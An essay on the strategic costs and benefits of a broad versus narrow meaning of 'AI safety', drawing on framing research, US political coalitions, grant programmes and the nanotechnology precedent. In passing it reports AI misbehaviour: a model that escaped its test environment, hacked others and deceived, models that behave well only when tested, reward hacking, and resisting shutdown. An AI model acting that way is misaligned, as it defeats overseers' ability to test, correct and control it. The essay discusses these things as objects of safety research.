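Sociologists use the word "frame" for a movement's account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what people should do about it. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) identifies four ways organisations align their frames with the concerns of possible supporters, based on field research in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. One is frame extension, in which a movement presents its cause as covering other issues it thinks matter to those supporters. For example, an organisation founded to prevent human extinction extends its frame when it starts to campaign about chatbots that befriend children.

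Another is frame bridging, which links groups that have compatible views but no previous organisational connection, while each keeps its own cause. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of later research, gives the example of West German activists who campaigned against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in the late 1980s and linked their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. A broad definition of AI safety is a form of extension, but groups that only want to back the same bill can use bridging instead.

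Gerhards and Rucht, two sociologists who studied the German campaigns, hypothesised that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups and mobilise more people, provided people can see a plausible connection between the problems. Research on Chile is consistent with this. The Chilean left's frame of the 1950s and 1960s dealt only with working-class issues and left out feminism. The "return to democracy" frame of the 1980s included feminists and others, but it also gave everyone a common opponent, the military government, so its success may owe as much to that opponent as to its breadth.

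Extension can cause problems inside a movement. According to Benford and Snow, it increased disputes in the Catholic liturgical movement and the American campaign for nuclear disarmament, where members argued about ideological purity, efficiency and turf. In the American labour movement of 1866 to 1886, members extended the frame in ways their leaders disliked, which made the movement unstable. People in AI safety could easily have the same arguments. They might disagree about whether someone who wants better chatbots for children really opposes the race to build more powerful AI, whether work on chatbots wastes scarce staff, and who may speak for "AI safety" to a parliament.

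### What a narrow meaning might cost

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that tying AI safety closely to existential risk could drive allies away. It may exclude researchers who are committed to safe AI but approach it differently. It could lead the public to believe the field deals only with extinction scenarios. People who doubt predictions of extinction may also resist safety measures they would otherwise accept.

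To show that the field is already broad, they reviewed its published research. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to mention a stage in a system's life, such as design, training or operation. The search, finished on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and tracing citations from eleven influential papers added another 117. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

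The largest group of these papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier when some of the training data is mislabeled. The next largest groups covered poor monitoring of AI systems, including the difficulty of seeing how they work, and systems built to the wrong specification. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behaviour", contained the few papers that directly discuss existential risk, along with work on whether an AI system would let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field belongs to the longer history of technological safety, and that its breadth challenges the view that AI safety is primarily about existential risk.

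The review's method made this kind of result likely. The search term "robust*" picks up a large technical literature on coping with bad data, whose authors may never have described their work as AI safety. The review also leaves out most preprints, as well as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, online forums that host much of the discussion of catastrophic risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions. The cut-off date also matters, because more than half of the safety papers in Silva's count appeared in 2025.

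The search was also narrow in that it had no terms for bias, fairness or discrimination, so a paper on those subjects would appear only if it also used one of the three safety words. The resulting field covers a broad range of engineering problems, and would most obviously attract allies who work on reliability and control.

The review shows that researchers have published a great deal on making AI systems safe without writing about extinction, but it doesn't show that all of this work should be called "AI safety". Similarly, a search for papers on animal health would show that many people study it, but not whether "medicine" should include veterinary work. To support the broader name, someone would have to test the three drawbacks directly, by asking researchers why they stayed away, finding out what the public thinks the field does, or checking whether sceptics reject a measure when its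 supporters mention extinction.

The claim about researchers has some indirect support. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) write that the perceived conflict between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" still affects how well people who develop and govern AI can trust each other and collaborate. But conflicts between communities have many causes, and changing a label might not end this one.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a Science editorial, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and said that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit AI's current and potential dangers. They noted that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that a sociotechnical approach studies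 AI's risks within wider social systems. On this view, the field needs social researchers as allies because it cannot do its work, including preventing future dangers, without their knowledge. A broader label alone would not satisfy Lazar and Nelson, or people who want a say in setting research priorities.

One potential ally remained wary even when a government adopted the broad meaning. In November 2023 the US Vice President called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, noted in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that many people applauded her for including current harms. But he was troubled that the speech still anchored policymaking to "safe AI". For someone who objects to the word "safety"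 itself, a broader definition may only extend the word to subjects where they think it does not belong.

### Casper, Christiano and the engineers

Researchers concerned with existential risk have debated such alliances. In 2022 Stephen Casper, who works mainly on interpretability, urged them to work on present problems such as self-driving cars, recommender systems and discrimination. He argued that these problems matter in themselves, that the tools and laws developed for them could help with graver risks later, and that the work would win allies. He thought the field had too many critics among people who ought to support it, and he saw "virtually no downside" to being more popular.

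His evidence was modest and came from conversations in the preceding months with some sympathetic outsiders, who felt dismissed by the community and had become more hesitant to get involved as a result. He was replying to Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who had warned that inoffensive commercial products could give alignment a bad name. Casper accepted the warning but thought it overwhelmingly clear that failing to engage with work on present harms caused more backlash.

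Christiano replied that he agreed with most of this and that it was good to help people with present-day goals, partly to make friends. But he wanted to be clear about what he was trying to do. He was writing about "mechanistic anomaly detection", a way to notice when a model produces its answer by an unusual internal process. He hoped it would catch an AI system that behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. He thought a reviewer who believed the aim was to prevent car crashes would find many of his technical choices strange, and that trying to please that reviewer would push the research in an unhealthy direction. Other readers might support the work because they misunderstood it, and he considered it somewhat dishonest to win support that way.

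Christiano also doubted that laws would transfer. Casper had suggested that rules on discriminatory systems could grow into a legal regime that slows the release of dangerous ones. Christiano thought that catastrophic risk called for extremely different regulations from autonomous weapons or discrimination. On the technical side, Casper answered that any misaligned model does bad things on some set of inputs, so he struggled to think of a tool that would find such faults but be useless for cars.

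A commenter on Casper's post raised a drawback Casper had not considered. The people the field most needs to influence might be the "technophiles" who build AI, many of whom see critics of present harms as scolds and culture warriors. If so, existential risk researchers would do better to set themselves apart from those critics and become known as reliable colleagues. The commenter added that they had already put a fair amount of effort into good relations with the other camp and could put in less.

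Whether Casper or the commenter is right depends on what the allies are needed for. Engineers inside AI companies can adopt a new safety technique without a vote in a legislature, and a reputation for moralising could do more harm there than a union's endorsement would do good. A campaign for a law does need votes, which few engineers can supply. The commenter offered no evidence of how many engineers would be put off, and Casper's only evidence was his own conversations. Researchers can also follow Casper's advice without adopting a broad definition, by collaborating with people who work on bias while describing their own subject as existential safety.

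### The campaign against the moratorium

In 2025 a broad coalition won a vote in the US Congress against a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which House Republicans had advanced. The Markup (2025) reports that Stanford researchers counted 131 AI regulations enacted by 43 states since 2016. In California, the ban threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals. Its opponents included the Teamsters (a transport workers' union), the civil-rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Inside Privacy also lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors as opponents.

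The opponents had different objections. The table lists some of them, drawn from Reason, StateScoop and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

| Opponent | Objection to the ban |
|---|---|
| Senator Marsha Blackburn, Republican | It would cover state laws that protect recording artists and laws against child sexual abuse material |
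| Senator Rand Paul, Republican | The federal government would be overreaching and preventing states from experimenting |
| Senator Maria Cantwell, Democrat | It would override consumer protection, including laws on robocalls, deepfakes and driverless cars |
| State chief information officers | It would hamper their work on public services and data protection |

None of these objections depends on catastrophic risk. The opponents all wanted the ban deleted, and they did not have to agree on how states should use the power they kept. They also had a common adversary in the large technology companies. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the ban as the top priority for these companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

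At least one member of the coalition, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, used "AI safety" broadly. Its *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) applied the phrase to the threatened state laws in general. But the NAACP and the evangelicals had reasons to oppose the ban regardless of what those laws were called, so the episode gives little reason to think they joined because of the label.

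The coalition nearly broke up before it won. Blackburn agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, on a version that would have lasted five years and exempted certain state laws. According to PBS, the changes included language on child safety and on a Tennessee law that restricts AI imitations of artists' voices. Blackburn then withdrew, saying the wording had problems. IAPP reports that Cantwell said the deal would do nothing to protect children or consumers and would give technology companies a new shield against lawsuits. Cruz believed the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed.

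On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. If Cruz was right about the compromise, many of the 99 would have accepted a five-year ban a day earlier, so the tally exaggerates how united the Senate was. The compromise also shows that when coalition partners share only an opponent, the opponent can weaken the coalition by offering each partner its own exemption. Groups concerned with catastrophe are at a disadvantage in such bargaining because laws on loss of control have few powerful supporters in Congress, unlike child safety and country music.

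By Leicht's account, those groups also contributed little to the victory. He writes that the effort by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, was minor compared with that of Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist. He thinks allies are most useful when the AI safety field has not recruited them. Senators gave way, in his view, because the opposition seemed to be a genuine grassroots movement. If safety organisations had spent the preceding years building a populist movement, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the protests as manufactured.

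### What message tests have found

Campaigners have since tested which concerns move people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

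They also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the well-publicised warnings of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Yet in various polls about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so many people evidently hold this concern without acting on it.

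Benford and Snow's review suggests another reason. Activists against nuclear weapons who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and kept going by appealing to duty instead. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, similarly told Transformer that the task is more to persuade people that they can make a difference than to persuade them that superintelligence is bad.

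Trippenbach and colleagues include staff of organisations that run or design campaigns, so they have a professional interest in showing that better messages work. The larger gap in their argument is what happens after people mobilise. They expect campaigns on everyday concerns to make AI a more important political issue, which would create demand for measures that also reduce the gravest risks. Leicht expects the opposite, because a politician can satisfy voters worried about jobs by passing a law about jobs, which would meet the public's demand for "AI regulation" without affecting catastrophic risk.

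Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives some evidence on whether concern about one AI harm can lead to concern about another. The research firm ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposed regulations.

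In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed speculative in the first round now seemed plausible.

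So mentioning present harms made people more willing to listen to the speaker but did not convince them of catastrophic risk. A real event that somewhat resembled the feared catastrophe did more to convince them. This fits Benford and Snow's account, in which a frame persuades people partly because they can see evidence for it and partly because they trust the person presenting it. The comparison is rough because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an argument that AI makes people "dumber", and because focus groups are too small to measure an effect precisely.

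Participants in the first round also supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. This is relevant to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's worry about sceptics, because disbelief in catastrophic risk did not turn these people against safety measures, even though the script had raised the subject. But they had also heard about jobs and children, and they might have reacted differently to a speaker who talked only of extinction.

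Both tests varied the message but not the meaning of "AI safety". A speaker can open with jobs and children without claiming that work on those issues is AI safety research. A narrow message can also reach a large audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. The title of one video from such collaborations advertised a trick that "Could Stop AI From Killing You". Views do not necessarily lead to votes, but the channel seems to have limited ControlAI's reach more than the subject did.

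### The alliances of 2026

The largest attempt to turn these concerns into one coalition began with a meeting at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes about 90 guests, including church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and Trump supporters, none of whom knew who else was coming. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the result in March as the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

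The declaration's supporters include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (part of the main American union federation), the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Parents RISE!, as well as ControlAI and PauseAI. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader among the individual endorsers. The declaration's 33 principles range from labels for bots to criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms. It also calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably.

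These partners have agreed on a long list of demands, but their common opponent is still prominent. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens with companies' "race to replace" people as creators, caregivers and workers, and Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the coalition presented the declaration as a pushback against Silicon Valley. The idea of replacement gives the problems the plausible connection that Gerhards and Rucht thought a wide frame needs. Lost jobs, children attached to chatbots and a loss of human control all become cases of machines taking over what people used to do.

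The coalition did this under the name "pro-human", so nobody had to agree on what "AI safety" means. That fits the 2024 advice of FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. In New Orleans they could do that and sign the same document as people who talk about extinction.

Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters that the institute commissioned, suggests that its central concern, superintelligence, did not need much help from the coalition's other issues. The conditional ban on superintelligence had 69% support, while 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI and 83% wanted powerful systems to have a prompt off switch. The headline result, that 80% preferred the coalition's general vision and 10% the alternative, is less informative because the first option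 combined child protection, privacy and human control, while the second offered speed and few rules. Agreeing with a principle also takes less effort than campaigning for it, which may be why existential risk does well in this poll and badly in Trippenbach and colleagues' test.

FLI has gone beyond bridging to frame extension. It was founded to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, and it now does child-safety work itself. It launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, "Protect What's Human", to push for what it calls commonsense AI safety rules. Florida's governor also directed state agencies to work with FLI on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This work may earn trust among parents and legislators, but it also uses staff time that could have gone to extreme risks. Whether it is worthwhile depends on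 how much of that trust carries over to FLI's work on those risks.

An organiser at PauseAI US told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. In the same article, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, predicted that people with a poor understanding of the situation would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He gave the example of data centres' water use, where the two sides often disagree about the facts.

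Leicht instead proposes separate organisations, each with a narrow issue and a constituency it can credibly claim to represent. He cites Encode, a youth group that has made progress on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Such groups can support safety bills when their interests coincide, and their mistakes do less damage to others' reputations. Encode later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so an organisation can keep a narrow identity and still join a broad alliance.

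Data centres are a hard test of the idea that everyone with a complaint about AI is a potential ally. A group that wants to slow AI development has an interest in limiting the supply of computing power, and opponents of data centres are numerous and organised. Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports on a campaign to halt data centre construction on public lands, but the campaign's objections concern legal questions, water, energy and the environment. A company that solved those problems would satisfy the campaigners and could still build as much computing power as before.

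Labour is also divided over data centres. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes white-collar workers who oppose the centres and blue-collar workers whose unions build them. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in September 2026 some unions joined AI companies in a new group that wants to work with governments on standards for the centres. Under a broad definition, opponents could call their position "AI safety" because it limits the growth of AI, and supporters could do the same because theirs sets standards for it. A group focused on catastrophe would still have to choose which side to support.

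## Does a broad term bring money and academic standing, and who receives them?

Supporters of a broad definition also expect it to make the field respectable, which helps researchers win grants, conference places and jobs. Krueger thinks people worried about extinction were seeking respectability when they began to say "AI safety" around 2015, and the paper he cites as an example appeared in 2016.

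### A cleaning robot in place of a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had given the best-known illustration of the danger. In the version retold in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a superintelligent system is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it stops people from interfering, because that would mean fewer paperclips. Problems of this kind seemed intractable, partly because a superintelligence can by definition outsmart the people studying it.

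*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same kind of failure in an office. If a cleaning robot earns a reward only for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands in its way, it will probably knock the vase over. Its objective, like that of Bostrom's world-destroying system, gives no weight to anything it leaves out. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases but cannot list everything else that the robot might damage.

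The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. It divides them into five research problems.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example with the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores most of the environment | It knocks over a vase to finish sooner |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | It earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision |
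| Scalable oversight | People can judge the behaviour but cannot afford to do so often | It has to tell a sweet wrapper from someone's phone without asking each time |
| Safe exploration | The system learns by trial and error, and some errors cost too much | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It uses harsh factory cleaning products in an office |

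Amodei and colleagues explicitly left out superintelligence, writing that people can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which can lead to imprecise speculation. They proposed experiments that a graduate student could start at once, such as training a speech-recognition system to detect when it has probably mistranscribed a noisy or accented recording. They expected this kind of work to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

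The older worry still appears in the paper. It describes reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which an AI system takes control of its own reward signal. It credits earlier work on wireheading to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. It also mentions research on agents that stop people from switching them off.

However, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an awkward model for a broad definition. It extended "AI safety" from superintelligence to mishaps as small as a broken vase, but only for accidents. Near the end, it lists fairness, privacy, deliberate misuse and economic effects as related subjects, which it supports but treats as separate. This is closer to the Engineering Conception than to the Safety Conception. If the paper did win academic standing, that is evidence that presenting catastrophic risk as an ordinary engineering problem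 helps. It is much weaker evidence that including harms such as biased loan decisions would help.

### What the paper won

Other researchers soon built on it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small computer games. In one, an agent earns its reward by reaching a goal, but a box blocks the way. The researchers also keep a second score that isn't part of the reward. They subtract 5 points from it if the agent pushes the box against a wall and 10 if it pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. An agent that is indifferent to the box can therefore earn a full reward and still do badly on the second score, which people can measure in an afternoon.

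The paper also became a standard reference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses its cleaning robot to explain AI safety. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark. It defines AI safety as the study of long-term risks from artificial general intelligence and then lists the paper's five problems as the topics of that study, so some readers still remembered the original aim despite the paper's modest presentation.

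The evidence that the paper opened up academic venues is weaker. Most of the safety papers in Silva's count appeared in 2025, nine years after *Concrete Problems*, which fits the arrival of powerful language models better than a change of wording in 2016. Silva's narrow definition may have missed earlier work on distributional shift that was not presented as safety research, so the true rise was probably less abrupt. The term is still not respectable everywhere. A researcher recently told Krueger that they worked on alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff".

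At least one funder was involved before *Concrete Problems* appeared, since the Future of Life Institute paid for part of Christiano's work on it. Burden attributes the later growth in talent and funding to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to the rapid progress of deep learning. On that account, an alarming book about a narrow subject helped bring in the donors. *Concrete Problems* may then have given machine-learning researchers a way to use the donors' money within their own field. It probably also helped that four of the paper's six authors worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, because colleagues might have taken the same five problems less seriously from outsiders.

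### Twenty million dollars for safe systems

A single grant programme shows more clearly who receives the money. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds academic research, invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It planned to spend $20 million over two years on about nine awards a year, each worth up to $1.5 million. Its partners were the foundation Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose causes include global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

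NSF said that safety requires systems that withstand extreme events and monitoring that catches anomalous behaviour. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their own system and say how they would test it. The call for proposals gives examples from medicine, criminal justice, finance and self-driving vehicles, and its description of the programme mentions neither extinction nor loss of human control. But the call also covered work relevant to people who worry about those outcomes. The behaviours NSF wanted to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is exactly what the paperclip factory does, and NSF invited methods for inspecting a model's internal logic.

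NSF also would not fund projects that made systems safer mainly by making them more accurate at standard tasks, or research on defending systems against attackers. A funder can therefore use a broad word in the title and still set firm limits in the rules.

NSF then announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Judging by its short summaries, four are about autonomous machines such as self-driving cars and home robots, two develop guarantees for reinforcement learning (training by reward), two help systems handle unfamiliar data or surroundings, and one is about power grids. The other two deal with generative AI. A team at Harvard is looking for ways to guarantee that systems like ChatGPT behave as intended. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois wants to enforce safety constraints on what such systems produce, to prevent discrimination and align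 the systems with human values. No summary mentions deception, loss of control or extinction, although the Harvard project has "Near and Long Term" in its title. NSF also funded a further project under the partnership, which will test its methods on small self-driving vehicles.

Most of these projects fall under safe exploration or distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues had noted that both problems already had a sizeable literature, and that researchers had done less on side effects, reward hacking and, to a lesser extent, oversight. The neglected problems are also the closest to Bostrom's scenario, in which the system understands its surroundings perfectly well but has the wrong objective. Most of the successful applicants to the broad call seem to have come from robotics and control engineering, which already had laboratories, students and test vehicles. However, two-sentence project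 summaries may leave out important details, and some of the work on reinforcement learning may turn out to apply to more dangerous systems.

For a funder who cares mainly about catastrophe, the partnership was worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the programme's money went to research relevant to catastrophe. This assumes that Open Philanthropy's $5 million was part of the planned $20 million, and that Open Philanthropy could have spent the same sum on equally good projects of its own choosing. If only the two projects on generative AI are relevant and all 11 projects received equal shares, the proportion was 18%, and the $5 million bought about $3.6 million of relevant research. One more relevant project would raise the proportion to 27% and the amount to about $5.5 million, so the answer depends on whether a third project counts as relevant.

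This calculation leaves out academic standing. NSF's director said the programme sent AI researchers a clear message about the importance of safety, and a private foundation cannot send universities that message with the same authority. A doctoral student who learns to verify a self-driving car might later work on more dangerous systems. These benefits could outweigh a shortfall of $1.4 million, but a list of awards does not measure them.

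The awards also show why totals for "AI safety" are hard to compare. A broad count would add $10.9 million to the field's funding, a count of only the generative AI projects would add about $2 million, and a count of only the projects whose summaries name a catastrophic risk would add nothing. Publication totals also shrink under a narrower definition, since only about 1% of Silva's safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biorisk. Claims that the field is growing, or that it is tiny beside the rest of AI research, mean little unless they state the definition used.

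### Who gets the job

A broad label also affects appointments. Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the UK AI Safety Institute, did not identify with "existential safety", but he could take the post without misrepresenting himself because the institute had the broader name.

This is one appointment, as described by the other director, Krueger, who does not say that Gal's research suffered or that the institute neglected catastrophe as a result. The example shows only that the label did not ensure that the person appointed shared the aim.

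Technical work may help prevent catastrophe even if the people doing it have other motives. *Concrete Problems* cites a 2015 paper by Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani on estimating a neural network's uncertainty. Amodei and colleagues thought this ability important because a system that misjudges an unfamiliar situation with high confidence could overload a power grid. A method that warns operators when a model's output is unreliable works equally well whether or not its inventor worries about extinction. If most of the necessary technical work is like this, a label that attracts many competent people is better than one that attracts a few committed ones.

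That reply is strongest when someone else sets the task and can check the result. Two scientists who test whether a model can help make a pathogen should get the same answer, whatever they believe about the end of the world. The reply is weaker for people who decide which tasks to set. Christiano, for example, wanted to catch a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test. Such a model need not be uncertain about anything, so a tool that detects uncertainty could miss it. A research director who does not expect such models has little reason to pay for a different tool. An institute that hires under a broad label can guard against this by writing the grave risks into its research programme, so that work on them does not depend on the director's convictions.

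### How "nanotechnology" changed hands

People who worry that a broad term will enrich someone else have a precedent in nanotechnology. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the word in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, though MIT Technology Review points out that he did not coin it. He used it to mean molecular machines that could position atoms precisely, build almost anything and copy themselves. He believed they could cure disease and end poverty, but warned that they could also cause mass destruction. Also in 1986, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to tell the public about both possibilities.

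In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced the word "nanotechnology" from 1986 to 2005 through interviews, congressional hearings, the journal *Science* and the Foresight Institute's newsletters. A second meaning appeared almost at once. In October 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funds for nanotechnology, which it defined as manufacture and measurement at a scale of 0.1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). This definition covered much existing physics and chemistry and did not require self-copying machines. The Foresight Institute objected to this "broader, British meaning".

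For some years, most scientists who had heard of nanotechnology regarded it as science fiction. The chemist Richard Smalley was an exception. He later acknowledged that Drexler's ideas had drawn him to the subject, and he spoke at the Foresight Institute's conferences in 1995 and 1997, before and after he won a Nobel Prize. At this stage, the futurists benefited from scientists' interest in the word "nanotechnology", because speakers like Smalley gave them credibility with the public and the press.

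The scientists then needed money because US government funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated during the 1990s, while spending on biomedical research rose rapidly. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a national initiative on nanotechnology was one way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences. Scientists borrowed the futurists' talk of revolution to do this, and one physicist recalled that colleagues seeking the funds had hyped the subject "way beyond Drexler".

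The broad term "nanotechnology" brought in federal money. The US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and defined the field by size, at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) records that the National Science Foundation (NSF) spent $85 million on nanotechnology in 1999 and requested $221 million for 2003. By 2023 the initiative had cost about $40 billion in total, according to NSF's *NNI at 20 Years*.

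Very little of this money reached the people who had made the word "nanotechnology" exciting. The Foresight Institute's *An Overview of Nanotechnology* says that most of it was not aimed at Drexler's goal of building things atom by atom. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, complained that the broader definition had let specialists attach the glamour of his vision to unrelated research. He also said that the resulting "funding coalition" feared that public concern about the dangers might interfere with its grants. If he was right, the researchers who received the money also had a reason to discredit the original warnings about those dangers.

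The two groups fell out in public. Smalley and Drexler argued in print in December 2003 over whether the molecular machines were possible, and The New Atlantis reported that the dispute grew more bitter after Congress passed a nanotechnology law that year. By 2005 the Foresight Institute had played down self-copying machines and restated its mission as ensuring that nanotechnology was used beneficially. McCray (2013), in *The Once & Future Nano King*, notes that Drexler's latest book replaced the word "nanotechnology" with "atomically precise manufacturing", which covers building things but not, for example, the effects of tiny particles on fish.

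Companies also used the nanotechnology label. For *Hedging Your Bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley interviewed 59 executives at 51 firms between 2004 and 2006, when American and European public funding was growing fast. They found no statistically significant relationship between how executives used the label and whether their firms worked at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometres. Among executives whose firms had the technology, 46% consistently claimed the label. Among those whose firms did not, 25% still claimed it, and another 46% used it with some audiences and avoided it with others. "We can play the nano card as we see fit," said one chief executive, who hoped to excite the public without alarming investors.

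The sample was small, and the researchers found about two-thirds of the firms through referrals, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. But they also cite an earlier study by Woolley, which found that only 298 of 1,682 firms listed in nanotechnology directories had the relevant capabilities. An investor who relied on those directories would have overestimated the size of the industry by a factor of more than five.

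The British definition of 1987 shows that the broader meaning existed long before the American money, and a reader's comment on an article in The New Atlantis dismisses the story that outsiders stole the word as a futurists' fable. Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, also found that the futurists helped widen the definition. Of the five communities she studied from the early 1980s to 2005, two, the futurists and government officials, formed the core of the field and at first extended its boundaries to gain money and cultural influence. The new resources attracted scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers, some of whom stretched the definition further to include themselves. The core groups then felt they were losing their identity and funding, and tried to enforce a narrow definition. Krueger's history of "AI safety" follows the same sequence, with insiders widening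 the term for strategic reasons and later coining "existential safety" to get their subject back.

### What the precedent can teach

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, drew a different lesson from this history in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). Luke Muehlhauser wrote the report to find out how young fields grow, and chose his cases partly for their resemblance to research on risks from advanced AI. He grouped molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them, as fields that had hardly grown in decades. He thought enthusiasts in both fields had sought popular attention before doing much technical work and had spoken dismissively of established scientists in neighboring fields, who then worked to keep them out.

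On this reading, Drexler's mistake was to antagonise chemists, and the breadth of the word had little to do with it. This suggests doing solid technical work and staying on good terms with neighbouring fields. *Concrete Problems* took much the same approach. Muehlhauser was very uncertain about his account, and said that the doubtful feasibility of molecular assemblers might explain the whole failure. The account is also impressionistic, and dates the national initiative to 2003 instead of 2000.

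Feasibility is also the first point on which the analogy with AI fails. Many chemists thought that Drexler's machines could not exist, and there were none to study. Researchers on loss of control can experiment on AI systems that already deceive people and exploit loopholes in their objectives. They are also less likely to be excluded from the neighbouring science, because many of them already work in it. *Concrete Problems*, for example, came from researchers in that field.

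The two fields also differ in how they are funded. Drexler's programme needed large public grants, and it had few other sources of money once the government defined nanotechnology by the size of the structures involved. Work on existential risk from AI had philanthropic funders before governments became interested. As long as those funders keep paying for it, a broad public programme adds to total funding even if most of its grants go to work on self-driving cars. The nanotechnology precedent would become more relevant if philanthropic funders came to think the subject was already adequately funded, or if public money grew large enough to determine which careers were open to young researchers.

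The largest difference between the two cases is that Drexler was promoting the technology he feared, so when his programme went unfunded, the danger also became more remote. Companies are building more powerful AI systems whether or not anyone funds research on controlling them. The AI case is therefore more worrying, because a broad definition could divert money from that research without stopping the systems from being built.

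## Does a broad term draw political attack?

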